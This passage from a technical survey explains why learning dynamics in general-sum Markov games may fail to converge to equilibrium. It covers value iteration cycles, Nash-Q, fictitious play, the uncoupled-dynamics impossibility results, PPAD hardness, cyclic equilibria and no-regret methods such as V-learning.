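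This doesn't contradict their proof that value iteration succeeds when the number of steps is known. When value iteration starts from zero, sweep n gives the right choices for a game with n steps left. In the two-state game, these are:

- With one step left, both players keep, because each gets 1 for keeping and nothing for sending.
- With two steps left, player 1 sends, because player 2 will keep on the last step and player 1 will then get 3.
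- With three steps left, player 2 sends, because player 1 will send on the next step and player 2 will then get 3.
- With four steps left, player 1 keeps, because player 2 would send play straight back.

Each choice is a best response to what the other player will do later, so the choices form an equilibrium of the finite game even though they never settle down. They would have to settle only to produce a stationary policy.

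In the two-state game, the exact number of steps affects the first move, however long the game is. Player 1 keeps in state 1 when 1,001 steps are left but sends when 1,002 are left. With γ = 3/4, a reward 1,000 steps away is worth about 10⁻¹²⁵ of its face value, so the final rewards themselves can't explain the switch. The end of the game affects the first move through a chain of replies that discounting doesn't weaken: what a player should do with n steps left depends on what the other will do with n − 1 left, and so on back to the last step.

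Running value iteration for longer is therefore no safer if the planner saves only the final policies. After 1,000 sweeps, both policies are to keep. If both players kept forever, player 1 could raise its value in state 1 from 4 to 9 by sending instead.

### Versions that converge to something else

Kearns and colleagues proved that value iteration converges in every general-sum game if the update at each state uses the most that each player can guarantee itself, whatever the other does, instead of an equilibrium payoff. The resulting policies are called security policies. Each player in effect solves its own zero-sum game against an imagined opponent who wants only to reduce its payoff, so Shapley's contraction applies to each player separately.

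For player 1, this imagined game is the zero-sum example from the previous section. Its guaranteed values are 4 and 3, and its security policy is to keep. Player 2 can guarantee itself 0 in state 1 and 4 in state 2, also by keeping. The procedure therefore converges to keep/keep, which is not an equilibrium because player 1 would gain 5 by sending. Player 1 misses this gain because it calculates its values as if player 2 would send play back at once.

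In *Friend-or-Foe Q-Learning in General-Sum Games*, Littman (2001) has the designer label each opponent in advance as a friend or a foe. Against a foe, the agent uses the guaranteed value, as in the security calculation. With a friend, it assumes everyone will choose the joint action that is best for the agent. Both updates always converge, because neither the guaranteed value nor the largest entry of a table can change by more than the largest change in any entry.

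In the two-state game, the friend version leads both players to send. Player 1 expects player 2 to keep in state 2, so it expects a value of 9 from state 1, but it gets nothing. Player 2 correctly expects to collect 3 each time player 1 sends. Zinkevich and colleagues report that in NoSDE games the friend and foe versions both converge to deterministic policies that are neither a stationary equilibrium nor a cyclic one. Steady values are good evidence of an equilibrium only if the procedure has been solving for an equilibrium at each state.

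### Nash-Q and its conditions

Hu and Wellman (1998) introduced Nash-Q, the best-known attempt to learn equilibria of general-sum games in this way, in *Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*. Nash-Q is sampled value iteration that selects a Nash equilibrium in each one-stage game. Hu and Wellman offered a proof that it converges to a Nash equilibrium under certain conditions. The proof depended on a lemma stating that the update is a contraction.

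Bowling (2000), in *Convergence Problems of General-Sum Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, found a flaw in the lemma's proof and gave a counterexample. Bowling also showed that stronger assumptions would make the lemma true, though for fewer games. Hu and Wellman (2003), in *Nash Q-Learning for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, then published a convergence proof under restrictions on the one-stage games that arise during learning.

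As Rawat sets out the theorem, the usual requirements on learning rates and exploration apply, and one of two further conditions must hold throughout the run:

- Every one-stage game has a global optimum, a joint action that gives all the agents their highest payoffs at once.
- Every one-stage game has a saddle point, an equilibrium in which no agent would be hurt if the others deviated.

The agents must also consistently use that type of equilibrium in their updates.

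The conditions restore the step of Shapley's proof that fails in general. At a global optimum, each agent's payoff is the largest entry in its own table. At a saddle point, it is the most that the agent can guarantee itself. Neither payoff can change by more than the largest change in the table's entries. The friend and foe updates use these same two quantities, so *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Shoham, Powers and Grenager, 2003) describes Nash-Q's convergence results as covering a friend class and a foe class of games.

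The two-state game meets neither condition. At sweep 6, the one-stage game in state 1 has a saddle point but no global optimum, because player 1 prefers to keep and player 2 would prefer player 1 to send. In state 2, both players prefer keeping, which makes it a global optimum but not a saddle point, because player 1 would be worse off if player 2 sent.

Shoham and colleagues thought it extremely unlikely that a game would satisfy the conditions, because the conditions apply to every intermediate table of Q-values and not just the final one. They found it hard to think of natural examples apart from zero-sum games and games with a shared payoff, where convergence was already known. Bowling and Veloso (2000), in *An Analysis of Stochastic Game Theory for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, had made a related objection to the original algorithm, that nobody can tell in advance whether the assumption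 about the intermediate games will continue to hold as learning proceeds.

The conditions are sufficient for convergence but not necessary. Hu and Wellman tested Nash-Q on two grid games, and the one-stage games that arose in both violated the conditions. According to Rawat, Nash-Q converged in every trial of the first game, which has a single set of equilibrium Q-values, while agents that each ran ordinary Q-learning converged in 20% of trials. In the second game, which has three sets, Nash-Q converged in 68% to 90% of trials. This suggests that multiple equilibria were the main difficulty in those experiments. But a unique equilibrium does not guarantee convergence for methods of this kind, since the two-state game has only one and value iteration cycles there from every starting guess.

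## The view that no general learning rule can be guaranteed to settle

Value iteration and iterated best response can fail to settle, but a better procedure might exist. Since the 1960s, game theorists have built a case that no procedure can be guaranteed to settle at an equilibrium in every game. They began by showing that one popular learning rule can fail, and have since extended the case to whole classes of rules, including rules that nobody has written down yet.

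### Fictitious play and Shapley's game

In fictitious play, each player best-responds to the opponent's record of past actions. This seems to prevent best-response cycles, because a long record changes slowly and one switch by the opponent no longer triggers an immediate switch in reply. Robinson proved in 1951 that the frequencies of the players' past actions converge to an equilibrium in every two-player zero-sum game. *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2022) describes fictitious play as the first of many rules known to converge in such games.

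In 1964, Shapley found a general-sum game with three actions per player in which it fails. In its usual form, the payoffs are as follows, with player 1's first:

| | Player 2: A | Player 2: B | Player 2: C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1: A | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Player 1: B | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Player 1: C | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |

Player 1 earns 1 by matching player 2, and player 2 earns 1 by playing one letter ahead of player 1 (A counts as the letter after C). In the only equilibrium, both players choose each letter a third of the time.

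Suppose both players start with A, and a player whose options are tied keeps its current action. Player 2 switches to B, player 1 follows, player 2 switches to C, and so on without end. Between switches, both players repeat the same actions. The first 12 of these phases last 1, 2, 4, 7, 12, 19, 29, 44, 66, 98, 145 and 214 steps.

The 66-step phase shows why the phases grow. It begins after step 118, when player 1 switches from A to B. By then player 1 has played A 76 times, B 11 times and C 31 times. Player 2 is already playing B and will keep playing it until B overtakes A in player 1's record. A leads C by 45 because player 1 kept playing A for 44 steps after A had edged ahead. C leads B by 20 because the same thing happened during the 19-step phase of the previous round. B therefore trails A by 65, so player 1 has to play B 66 times before player 2 reacts. In general, the length of a phase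 is the sum of the lengths of the phase just before it and the phase three before it, plus three steps, so the phases grow geometrically, each about 47% longer than the last.

The latest phase always makes up about a third of the whole record, so even the averages never settle. Player 1's record at the end of four successive spells on one letter looks like this:

| After step | Share of A | Share of B | Share of C |
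|---|---|---|---|
| 118 | 64% | 9% | 26% |
| 282 | 27% | 62% | 11% |
| 641 | 12% | 27% | 61% |
| 1,419 | 60% | 12% | 27% |

In the long run, each letter's share keeps swinging between about 13% and 59%. In matching pennies, the averages converge instead. With the same starting rule, its phases last 1, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 steps, so each phase after the second is only two steps longer than the one before. After n phases, the record holds about n² steps, about 2n of them from the latest phase, so the latest phase's share of the record shrinks towards zero.

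In the long run, the players in Shapley's game earn more by cycling than they would in equilibrium, where each averages 1/3 per step. In the cycle, one player or the other earns 1 at every step, and each player's long-run average stays between about 0.41 and 0.59.

### Uncoupled rules

Shapley's game shows that fictitious play can fail to converge. In *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, Hart and Mas-Colell (2003) proved that no uncoupled rule of a broad type is guaranteed to converge to equilibrium, even when every game under consideration has only one equilibrium. A rule is uncoupled if the change in a player's strategy can depend on everyone's current strategies and on that player's own payoffs, but not on anyone else's payoffs. Fictitious play and best-response rules are uncoupled, and so is any learner that uses only its own rewards. The proof doesn't assume that players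 try to improve their payoffs or are sensible in any other way.

Their proof uses a game that Jordan introduced in 1993. Three players each choose heads or tails. Player 1 wants to differ from player 2, player 2 from player 3, and player 3 from player 1. A player who matches gets nothing. Player i gets aᵢ for differing by playing heads and 1 for differing by playing tails. In Jordan's game, all the aᵢ are 1. With only two choices, the three players can't all differ from the player they want to differ from, so there is no equilibrium without randomization. The only equilibrium in Jordan's game is for everyone to play heads half the time.

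Write x₁, x₂ and x₃ for the players' current probabilities of heads, and suppose that some uncoupled rule always converges. The contradiction then takes five steps:

1. Change a₃ slightly and leave the other payoffs alone. Player 3 is now indifferent only if player 1 plays heads with probability y = a₃/(1 + a₃), so the equilibrium moves from (½, ½, ½) to (y, ½, ½).
2. The rule must be at rest at the equilibrium of the new game. In particular, player 1 doesn't move at (y, ½, ½).
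3. Player 1's own payoffs are the same in both games. An uncoupled rule therefore moves player 1 in the same way in both, so player 1 doesn't move at (y, ½, ½) in Jordan's game either, although that point is not an equilibrium there.
4. This holds for every y close to ½. A small change in x₁ alone therefore has no effect on player 1's speed. The Jacobian at the equilibrium is the table of such effects, with one row for each player's speed and one column for each player's probability. Its first diagonal entry is zero, and the same argument applied to the other two players makes the whole diagonal zero.
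5. The eigenvalues of the Jacobian give the rates at which small disturbances grow or shrink, and they add up to the sum of the diagonal. At a stable equilibrium all of them have negative real parts, so their sum would be negative. Here it is zero.

If the Jacobian's determinant isn't zero, at least one eigenvalue must have a positive real part, so some small disturbances grow and push play away from the equilibrium.

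At (y, ½, ½), player 1 is indifferent between heads and tails in both games. Playing heads more often than tails may be a mistake or what equilibrium requires, depending on player 3's payoffs, which an uncoupled rule can't use. The two-state game from the previous section has the same structure. Player 1 has to send two thirds of the time there, and player 2's rewards alone determine that fraction.

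The replicator dynamic, which is multiplicative weights with very small steps, shows this instability. In Jordan's game, player 1's strategy x₁ changes at the rate x₁(1 − x₁)(1 − 2x₂), and the other players follow the same formula around the ring. The eigenvalues at the equilibrium are −½ and ¼ ± 0.43i. Because of the negative eigenvalue, the players return to ½ if all three deviate from it in the same direction by the same amount. Any difference between them grows, doubling about every 2.8 units of time as play spirals outwards.

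The theorem applies to any family of games that includes all the games within some distance of Jordan's, however small, so it does not depend on his exact payoffs. A learner that knew every payoff to within a millionth would still have no reliable uncoupled rule of this type. Hart and Mas-Colell also give a two-player example, in which each player picks a point in a disc.

Flokas, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and colleagues studied no-regret learning, in which a player does about as well over time as the best fixed action would have done. According to Milionis and colleagues' summary of the 2020 result, a standard family of these rules, which includes multiplicative weights, fails to make any equilibrium that involves randomization asymptotically stable in effectively all games. A rule can have the best possible regret guarantees and still be unstable in this way.

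### How far the theorem reaches

Hart and Mas-Colell's theorem covers deterministic rules that run in continuous time, vary smoothly with the players' strategies, and respond only to the current strategies. It also requires small disturbances near the equilibrium to die out exponentially, so it doesn't cover some slower forms of convergence. Practical training breaks several of these conditions because it proceeds in finite steps, uses random samples, and often uses memory. Hart and Mas-Colell mention uncoupled rules that stay close to equilibrium most of the time but leave it infinitely often. Rules that combine random experimentation with memory can do better still.

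Uncoupled rules can also converge when the family of games is narrow enough, as with zero-sum games. Hart and Mas-Colell point out that a player who knows the game belongs to such a family already knows something about the other player's payoffs, which in a zero-sum game are the negatives of one's own.

Hart and Mas-Colell contrast this with correlated equilibrium, in which a shared signal coordinates the players' choices. Some uncoupled rules are known to converge to correlated equilibria in every game, but none of the type they consider can do this for Nash equilibria, where the players randomize independently. Half in jest, they call this a "Coordination Conservation Law", according to which coordination has to enter through either the equilibrium concept or the learning rule. Learners must therefore share information during training if they are to end with independent policies. Otherwise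 the target has to allow correlated play, and computing such a target in Markov games brings its own difficulties.

### A game that defeats rules with full information

Value iteration is not uncoupled, because the planner knows everyone's rewards, so Hart and Mas-Colell's theorem can't explain why it cycles. When a game has one equilibrium, a rule with full information can compute it and move everyone straight towards it, as Hart and Mas-Colell themselves point out. The remaining question is whether a rule that may use all the payoffs and any amount of computation can work in every game.

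Milionis and colleagues proved that it can't, given a demanding definition of convergence. They consider every deterministic rule that maps the current joint strategy continuously to the next one. The players may share any information and need not be trying to improve their payoffs. The game, which Kohlberg and Mertens introduced in 1986, is this one:

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
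| Top | 1, 1 | 0, −1 | −1, 1 |
| Middle | −1, 0 | 0, 0 | −1, 0 |
| Bottom | 1, −1 | 0, −1 | −2, −2 |

Six of the nine cells are equilibria. They form a loop from top-left to top-right, middle-right, middle-centre, bottom-centre, bottom-left and back to top-left. At each step one player changes action and is indifferent between the old action and the new one, so every mixture of the two is also an equilibrium. The game has no other equilibria, so the full set is a closed ring with six sides.

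The shape of this ring causes the problem. The space of all joint strategies has no holes, so we can stretch a film across the ring. Suppose a continuous rule leaves every equilibrium where it is and brings all other points as close to the ring as we like. After enough steps, the whole film would lie close to the ring while its edge still ran once around it. That would require tearing the film, which a continuous rule can't do. Milionis and colleagues use a more general tool from topology, the Conley index, which also covers rules that move play along the ring.

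Milionis and colleagues' definition of convergence allows an adversary to nudge play by an arbitrarily small amount between periods when play follows the rule. They compare this to an adversary manipulating a computer's rounding errors. A point is called chain recurrent if play can leave it and return with the help of such nudges. A rule converges in their sense only if its chain recurrent points are exactly the game's equilibria, and no rule meets this condition in the game above.

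### Two limits of the impossibility theorem

*Nash-convergence of Game Dynamics and Complexity* (Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, February 2026), by two of the same researchers and a new co-author, sets out more precisely what the theorem requires. It notes that some rules do "just converge" in the ring game. For example, a rule can move play in a straight line towards one chosen equilibrium, slowing to a halt at any equilibrium on the way. Play then ends at an equilibrium from every starting point.

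This rule fails the stronger test because the equilibria are connected. After play reaches the chosen equilibrium, tiny nudges can carry it around the ring, because the rule does not pull it back. Another nudge then takes it off the ring, and it crosses the interior again on its way back. A guarantee that every undisturbed path ends at an equilibrium may satisfy a mathematician, but sampling errors constantly disturb real training.

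The theorem also depends on the game being degenerate, meaning that it has coincidental extra ties between payoffs. For instance, all three of player 1's actions give a payoff of 0 against centre. Payoffs drawn at random from a continuous range produce such ties with probability zero. Games without them have a finite, odd number of separate equilibria, and the straight-line rule passes even the strong test in every such game. Milionis and colleagues had already proposed a rule of this kind in 2022, and Biggar and colleagues repaired a gap in its continuity.

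Milionis and colleagues tried to make the theorem less fragile by using approximate equilibria. Near the ring game, the joint strategies from which neither player can gain more than a small ε form a thickened ring, which still has a hole. The impossibility therefore extends to games with slightly different payoffs, including non-degenerate ones, for ε up to about 0.09 by their calculations when payoffs lie between 0 and 1. But this version requires the chain recurrent points to fill the entire set of approximate equilibria. In a non-degenerate game near the ring game, the straight-line rule converges to an exact equilibrium, which is inside that set. It fails the requirement only because the rest of the set isn't chain recurrent under the rule. This seems a weak objection to a rule whose users want one good joint strategy.

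*Homological Barriers to Stable Learning of First-Order Nash Equilibria* (Soleymani, Farina and colleagues, 2026) shows the same obstacle in a setting closer to neural networks, where each player adjusts continuous numbers and an equilibrium only has to rule out gains from small adjustments. The paper constructs a zero-sum game with three numbers per player and a quadratic payoff. Its equilibria form a six-sided ring and one separate point. No continuous learning rule can both remain at each of these equilibria once there and converge stably to the set from every starting point. This barrier applies to gradient methods, including those with momentum or changing step sizes.

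This is consistent with Shapley's convergence theorem, which applies to games with finitely many actions and payoffs that are linear in each player's probabilities. In Soleymani and colleagues' game, a player's payoff can curve upwards in its own numbers, so a point that no small change improves on need not be better than points further away. The impossibility also holds throughout an open set of nearby games when the target is a set of approximate equilibria. It does not apply to randomized methods or to methods that aim for one selected equilibrium, though for the latter the difficulty becomes finding that equilibrium.

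### The cost of computing each step

The straight-line rule is hardly a learning rule, because the players must already have found an equilibrium to know which way to move, and they could then just play it. This suggests a weaker but more relevant form of the impossibility claim, which is that convergent rules exist but nobody can compute their steps in a reasonable time.

Finding a Nash equilibrium from a table of payoffs is as hard as any problem in a class called PPAD, even with two players. PPAD contains every problem that can be translated into the following one. A vast but finite network is made up of separate one-way paths. You are given the start of one path, and from any point you can quickly work out the next point and the previous one. The task is to find the end of some path. Your path must end somewhere because the network is finite, but it may be exponentially long, and nobody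 knows a shortcut that always works. If all of PPAD were in P, the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, there would be a fast method for every such game. Most researchers doubt that PPAD is in P, but nobody has proved that it isn't.

Even a rough approximation to an equilibrium may be hard to compute. For two players and payoffs between 0 and 1, fast algorithms find joint strategies from which neither player can gain more than about 0.31 by switching strategies alone. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players*, show that if PPAD problems take close to exponential time, then for some fixed number of players no polynomial-time algorithm can always keep this possible gain below 0.99.

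The assumption resembles the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns a standard logic problem. Preprints from OpenAI and from Anthropic's Claude report faster algorithms for that problem, which would refute the hypothesis. Deng and colleagues explain that the reported speedups are too small to contradict the PPAD version directly. Another OpenAI preprint reports a proof of a conjecture about PPAD. Earlier work showed that if this conjecture is true, then in certain many-player games it is PPAD-hard even to find strategies that leave all but a small fraction of the players roughly satisfied.

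Even if finding an equilibrium is hard, a convergent rule could still have steps that are quick to compute, because it might need exponentially many of them. Biggar and colleagues therefore ask whether the individual steps could be quick to compute. For the straight-line rule they can't be, unless P = PPAD. Each step points directly at an equilibrium, so it defines a line that contains one. For two players, finding the equilibria on a given line is easy because it reduces to solving quadratic inequalities in one unknown, so computing a single step would be enough to find an equilibrium. A second type of rule divides the strategy space into regions and moves toward a different equilibrium in each. If its steps were quick to compute, one could use a randomly chosen point to test whether a game has more than one equilibrium, and NP would equal RP, which is widely believed to be false.

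Their third result covers any rule that comes with a progress measure, a number that improves at every step until play reaches equilibrium. If both the rule and the measure were quick to compute, finding an equilibrium would reduce to local search, which keeps moving to a better neighbour until there is none. PPAD would then equal a smaller class called CLS, which researchers also consider unlikely. Exploitability is quick to compute from a payoff table, so unless PPAD equals CLS, no quickly computed rule can reach equilibrium in every game while lowering exploitability at every step. Occasional rises in exploitability during training are therefore not a sign that the rule is badly designed.

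For rules without a quick progress measure, Biggar and colleagues offer only the Impossibility Conjecture: if some rule converges to equilibrium in every game, and each of its steps takes polynomial time to compute, then P = PPAD. They also explain why the usual style of proof is unlikely to settle it. Such a proof would construct an equilibrium by querying the supposed rule at a moderate number of points. They describe an opponent who answers every query with a small step of a standard dynamic, which the questioner could have calculated alone. Afterwards, the opponent can always build a convergent rule that agrees with all the answers. Therefore, if P and PPAD differ, there are games in which the queries do not help the questioner find an equilibrium.

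The conjecture still appears to be open in December 2026. OpenAI's release of 722 mathematical manuscripts in October settled many problems in theoretical computer science. An index of the manuscripts in that field, *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), lists the preprint on the PPAD conjecture but no title on convergent game dynamics. Fortnow (2026) writes in *Open No More* that the release brings P versus NP no closer to an answer. In November, Soleymani and colleagues cited Biggar and colleagues for their work on computational difficulty but did not mention a resolution.

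The strongest version of the view has two parts, and only the first has been proved unconditionally. Hart and Mas-Colell's proof covers smooth uncoupled rules and holds across an open set of games. For rules with full information, the obstacle in ordinary games is the amount of computation required, and this part depends on both a conjecture and the unproved assumption that P and PPAD differ.

### Particular games and shared information

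A guarantee for every game fails if a single game has a single bad starting point, so we can infer little from its failure about how often a training run will cycle. In the ring game, the failure could be very mild. Milionis and colleagues calculate that if a rule makes the ring attracting, whatever fails to reach it has the topological signature of a single unstable resting point. Their proof allows a rule that fails only at such a point and on a thin set of paths leading into it, in which case almost every run would reach an equilibrium. Hart and Mas-Colell's instability is more serious because it pushes play away from the equilibrium itself, but it too concerns particular games.

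In other games, simple uncoupled rules do settle. Wang, Acharya and colleagues prove in *Last-iterate Convergence for Symmetric, General-sum, 2×2 Games Under the Exponential Weights Dynamic* that the current strategies, not just their averages, converge under a version of multiplicative weights in symmetric games with two players and two actions. The intersection from the first section can have this form if the two drivers face the same payoffs. A developer who trains agents on one known game needs to know how the rule behaves in that game and can't learn this from a theorem about all games.

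Not every training set-up is uncoupled, either. A company that trains two agents together usually wrote both reward functions and can let each agent's update use the other's rewards. In the two-state game, a planner with both reward tables can calculate the equilibrium directly, as in the previous section, and both agents can then move straight to it. Neither theorem rules this out. The computational obstacle concerns the worst case as games grow, and this game has only two states and two actions. For agents with millions of possible strategies, access to all the rewards removes Hart and Mas-Colell's obstacle, but computing an equilibrium may still take too long.

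## The view that a fixed policy is the wrong goal

The impossibility results above assume that learning should end at a Nash equilibrium, which in a Markov game usually means one stationary policy per agent. Some researchers have changed that goal. One group accepts a repeating sequence of policies as an equilibrium. Another requires only that the agents' average play over the whole run come close to a weaker kind of equilibrium.

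### Cyclic equilibrium

A cyclic policy is a finite list of stationary joint policies π₁, …, πₖ. The agents play one policy per step and return to π₁ after πₖ. What happens next depends on the stage of the cycle, so each stage j has its own values:

Vᵢʲ(s) = Σₐ πⱼ(a | s) · Qᵢʲ(s, a)

Qᵢʲ(s, a) = Rᵢ(s, a) + γ · Σₛ′ T(s′ | s, a) · Vᵢʲ⁺¹(s′)

Here stage k + 1 means stage 1. Zinkevich and colleagues call the list a cyclic equilibrium if no agent can gain by changing its action at any stage, in any state. They imagine a referee with a clock who tells the agents the current stage. A stationary equilibrium is a cyclic equilibrium with only one stage. Unlike tit-for-tat, a cyclic policy does not react to the other agents' earlier actions.

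Zinkevich and colleagues get such a cycle from ordinary value iteration in three steps:

1. Run value iteration for T sweeps.
2. Find the earlier sweep whose values are closest to the final ones. If it is k sweeps back, the cycle has length k.
3. Take the last k policies in reverse order.

The order has to be reversed because sweep n gives the right choices when n steps are left, and the number of steps left falls as play goes forward. In the two-state game, where value iteration repeats a five-sweep pattern, the method gives this cycle:

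| Stage | Player 1's choice in state 1 | Player 2's choice in state 2 | State reached in play | Rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Keep | Keep | 2 | 3, 1 |
| 2 | Keep | Keep | 2 | 3, 1 |
| 3 | Keep | Send | 2 | 0, 0 |
| 4 | Send | Send | 1 | 0, 3 |
| 5 | Send | Keep | 2 | 3, 1 |

Play joins this path from any starting point. At stage 3, sending is worth more to player 2 than keeping (4.66 against 4.53), because player 1 will send at stage 4 and player 2 will then collect 3. Neither player can gain by changing any of the other choices either. Over a full cycle, player 1 averages 1.8 per step and player 2 averages 1.2. In the game's only stationary equilibrium, they average about 1.21 and 1.13, so both do better by cycling.

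If the players used the same policies in the original order, player 1 would send in state 1 just before player 2 sent play straight back. Player 1 could then gain by always keeping.

Theorem 2 of Zinkevich and colleagues covers every NoSDE game (the class of two-state games without a deterministic stationary equilibrium) and every starting guess. If the selection rule picks the equilibrium with the highest total payoff, the method returns an exact cyclic equilibrium after a finite number of sweeps. In the two-state game, the values only approach their loop, but the choices repeat exactly, and the cyclic equilibrium consists only of those choices.

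In other games the match may be approximate. If the final values differ by at most ε from those k sweeps earlier, no agent can gain more than εγ/(1 − γᵏ) by deviating at any stage. With γ = 3/4, this bound is 3ε for a stationary policy but only 0.98ε for a cycle of length five. The longer cycle has a smaller bound because the mismatch occurs only once per cycle, so each recurrence is discounted more.

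The values stay within a bounded range, so they must eventually come close to an earlier set of values. But this argument gives very weak guarantees. In the two-state game there are four values, each between 0 and 12. If we divide each range into intervals of 0.1, there are 120⁴ combinations, or about 207 million, and two sets of values are guaranteed to share a combination only after that many sweeps. With ten states the number is about 4 × 10⁴¹. Zinkevich and colleagues left open how many sweeps the method needs in general and how long the resulting cycles are.

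By Fink's theorem, a discounted game always also has a stationary equilibrium, so the agents never have to cycle. The theorem does not apply when players care about long-run average rewards, and then they may have to cycle. *Cyclic Markov Equilibria in Stochastic Games* (Flesch, Thuijsman and Vrieze, 1997) describes a three-player game of this kind whose only equilibria are cyclic. In one of them, the players take turns, and the player whose turn it is ends the game with probability one half.

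### Regret and average play

An agent's regret after T rounds of a one-shot game is the amount it could have gained by playing its best single action throughout, with the other agents' moves unchanged:

Regretᵢ(T) = maxₐ Σₜ uᵢ(a, a₋ᵢᵗ) − Σₜ uᵢ(aᵗ)

Here uᵢ is agent i's payoff, aᵗ is the joint action in round t, and a₋ᵢᵗ is the actions of the other agents in that round. An agent has vanishing regret if its regret per round goes to zero.

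Shapley's three-letter game from the previous section is an example. After 641 steps of fictitious play, player 1 has earned 257. It would have earned 263 by playing A throughout, and less with either other letter, so its regret is 6. Player 2 has earned 384 and could have earned 390, so its regret is also 6. After 1,419 steps, each player's regret is 7, or about 0.005 per step. Regret rises by one each time the player switches letters, and the switches become rarer.

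Suppose we draw one of the past rounds at random and have both players repeat what they did in it. The most a player can gain on average by instead committing to one action before the draw is its regret per round. So if every player's regret is at most εT, the record of play is a coarse correlated equilibrium to within ε, and the converse also holds. *Hardness of Independent Learning and Sparse Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games* (Foster, Golowich and Kakade, 2023) states the same equivalence for Markov games, with policies in place of actions.

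In Shapley's game, fictitious play quickly reaches an approximate coarse correlated equilibrium, even though the players' averages never settle. Most games have many coarse correlated equilibria, and vanishing regret brings the average close to the set of them, but the average can keep moving within that set.

Fictitious play has no such guarantee in general, because an opponent who knows the rule can exploit it. Multiplicative weights guarantees that regret grows no faster than the square root of the number of rounds, whatever the other agents do. Ignoring constants, reaching an error of 0.1 takes about 100 rounds. The agents don't need to know each other's payoffs, so for one-shot games this weaker goal avoids both obstacles from the previous section.

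### Why states make the weaker goal hard

One could extend this result by treating a whole Markov game as a one-shot game in which each action is a complete policy, but standard no-regret rules would then need a weight for every policy. An agent with two actions, ten states and ten steps has 2¹⁰⁰ deterministic policies, even if it ignores the history of play.

The difficulty is not limited to this approach. Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang (2022), in *The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games*, proved that computing a stationary coarse correlated equilibrium is PPAD-hard, which makes it as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium of a one-shot game. The result holds for two players who take turns, with a fixed discount factor and a fixed error, if neither player may gain more than that error by deviating from any starting state. When only one player acts in each state, as in the two-state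 game, a coarse correlated equilibrium amounts to a Nash equilibrium.

The problem is hard because one rule must be right on every visit to a state. It becomes easy if the policy may change with the step number. For a game of known length, a planner can work backwards as before, using linear programming to find a coarse correlated equilibrium of each one-stage game. For a discounted game, the planner can ignore everything after a certain number of steps, since later rewards hardly count.

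The problem remains hard without turn-taking. *The Complexity of Computing Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Markov Games* (Farina, Kontogiannis and colleagues, 2026) studies two-player games in which both players affect the rewards but only one affects the next state. A coarse correlated equilibrium in these games can involve real correlation and need not resemble a Nash equilibrium, but finding a stationary one is still PPAD-hard, even with two actions per player. No-regret learning can efficiently find a coarse correlated equilibrium in these games if the players may share one random draw at the start and use it to choose a complete pair of stationary policies. The draw can link what the players do in different states, which a rule based only on the current state cannot do.

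Foster and colleagues asked whether agents that learn independently could at least achieve vanishing regret when they all run the same algorithm. They measured regret against every alternative policy, including those that react to earlier moves. If PPAD problems have no fast algorithm, then no fast algorithm can achieve this, even for two agents whose policies depend only on the state and the step. A similar result holds for three agents whose policies have memory. Both results hold even if a central computer knows the whole game and chooses every agent's policy, provided that the agents randomize independently within each episode. If the game is unknown, the number of episodes needed grows exponentially with the number of agents, without any assumption about PPAD.

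The proof embeds a one-shot game in a Markov game whose players play it repeatedly within an episode. Suppose training has produced T joint policies with low regret. An agent that deviates faces one of these policies, drawn at random, without knowing which. It can identify the policy from its opponent's early moves, and the number of moves it needs grows only with the logarithm of T. It can then best-respond for the rest of the episode. Because regret is low, even this deviation gains almost nothing, so some of the T policies must contain near-equilibrium play of the one-shot game, which a computer can search for. Any fast algorithm for getting low regret could therefore be used to find Nash equilibria quickly.

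### V-learning and the shared draw

Jin, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *V-Learning*, avoid this obstacle by giving up low regret during training. Each agent keeps an estimated value for every state and step, but no Q-values. It also runs a separate no-regret rule at every state and step, of a kind that needs to see only the payoff of the action it took. On each visit, the agent does the following:

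1. It draws an action from the local rule and observes its own reward and the next state.
2. It moves its value estimate towards the reward plus the estimated value of the next state, plus a bonus that shrinks with the number of visits and encourages exploration.
3. It reports the result to the local rule, which updates its probabilities.

The agents do not communicate or observe each other's actions during training. Up to logarithmic factors, they need on the order of H⁵SA/ε² episodes to find a coarse correlated equilibrium with error ε, where H is the number of steps in an episode, S is the number of states and A is the largest number of actions any agent has. With ten steps, ten states, two actions and an error of 0.1, this is about 200 million episodes, ignoring constants. The number of agents barely affects this total. In earlier methods based on value iteration, the number of episodes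 grew with the number of joint actions, which is ten billion for ten agents with ten actions each.

The agents play the result by drawing a random past episode and using the policies they had then for the current state, rather than by using their final policies. At the next state they draw again, from earlier visits to that state. All the agents must draw the same episodes, so someone has to send them a common random seed before play begins, but after that they act separately. An agent that opts out can't exploit the others by working out which policy they will follow for the rest of the episode, because the policy changes with each draw.

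The guarantee fails without the seed. V-learning is fast and its agents randomize independently during training, so Foster and colleagues' theorem implies that the policies they play along the way cannot always have vanishing regret unless PPAD problems are easy. The agents also have to store their past policies, which by Jin and colleagues' estimate takes about 80 billion numbers for two agents in the example above, again ignoring constants.

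### The cost of learning without a shared draw

*Independent Reinforcement Learning in Discounted Markov Games* (Yorulmaz, Aydın and Başar, September 2026) gives an algorithm for agents that share nothing with each other. Each agent's regret per episode falls at the rate T^(−3/(3H+1)), even against deviations that use memory. The guarantee applies to every general-sum game with finitely many states and actions, provided that each agent learns the exact Q-values of its own actions after every episode. A second version estimates these Q-values from play and needs every state to come up reasonably often.

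The algorithm changes behaviour slowly at the early steps of an episode and quickly at the late ones. How much a deviation gains at a late step depends on which states it leads to, and therefore on the other agents' earlier choices. If those choices shift quickly, the agents have no stable problem to learn at the later steps. In a run of a million ten-step episodes, the learning rate at the last step is about 170,000 times the rate at the first.

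For ten-step episodes the rate is T^(−3/31). Ignoring constants, reaching an error of 0.1 takes about 20 billion episodes, and each step added to the episode length multiplies this number by ten. With the constants included, the theorem as stated requires more than 10⁵⁶ episodes for two agents with two actions each. These are worst-case guarantees. In Yorulmaz and colleagues' tests on four small games, the agents' regret per episode fell within 1,000 episodes when they had exact Q-values. It also fell in the tests with estimated values, which ran for 500,000 episodes.

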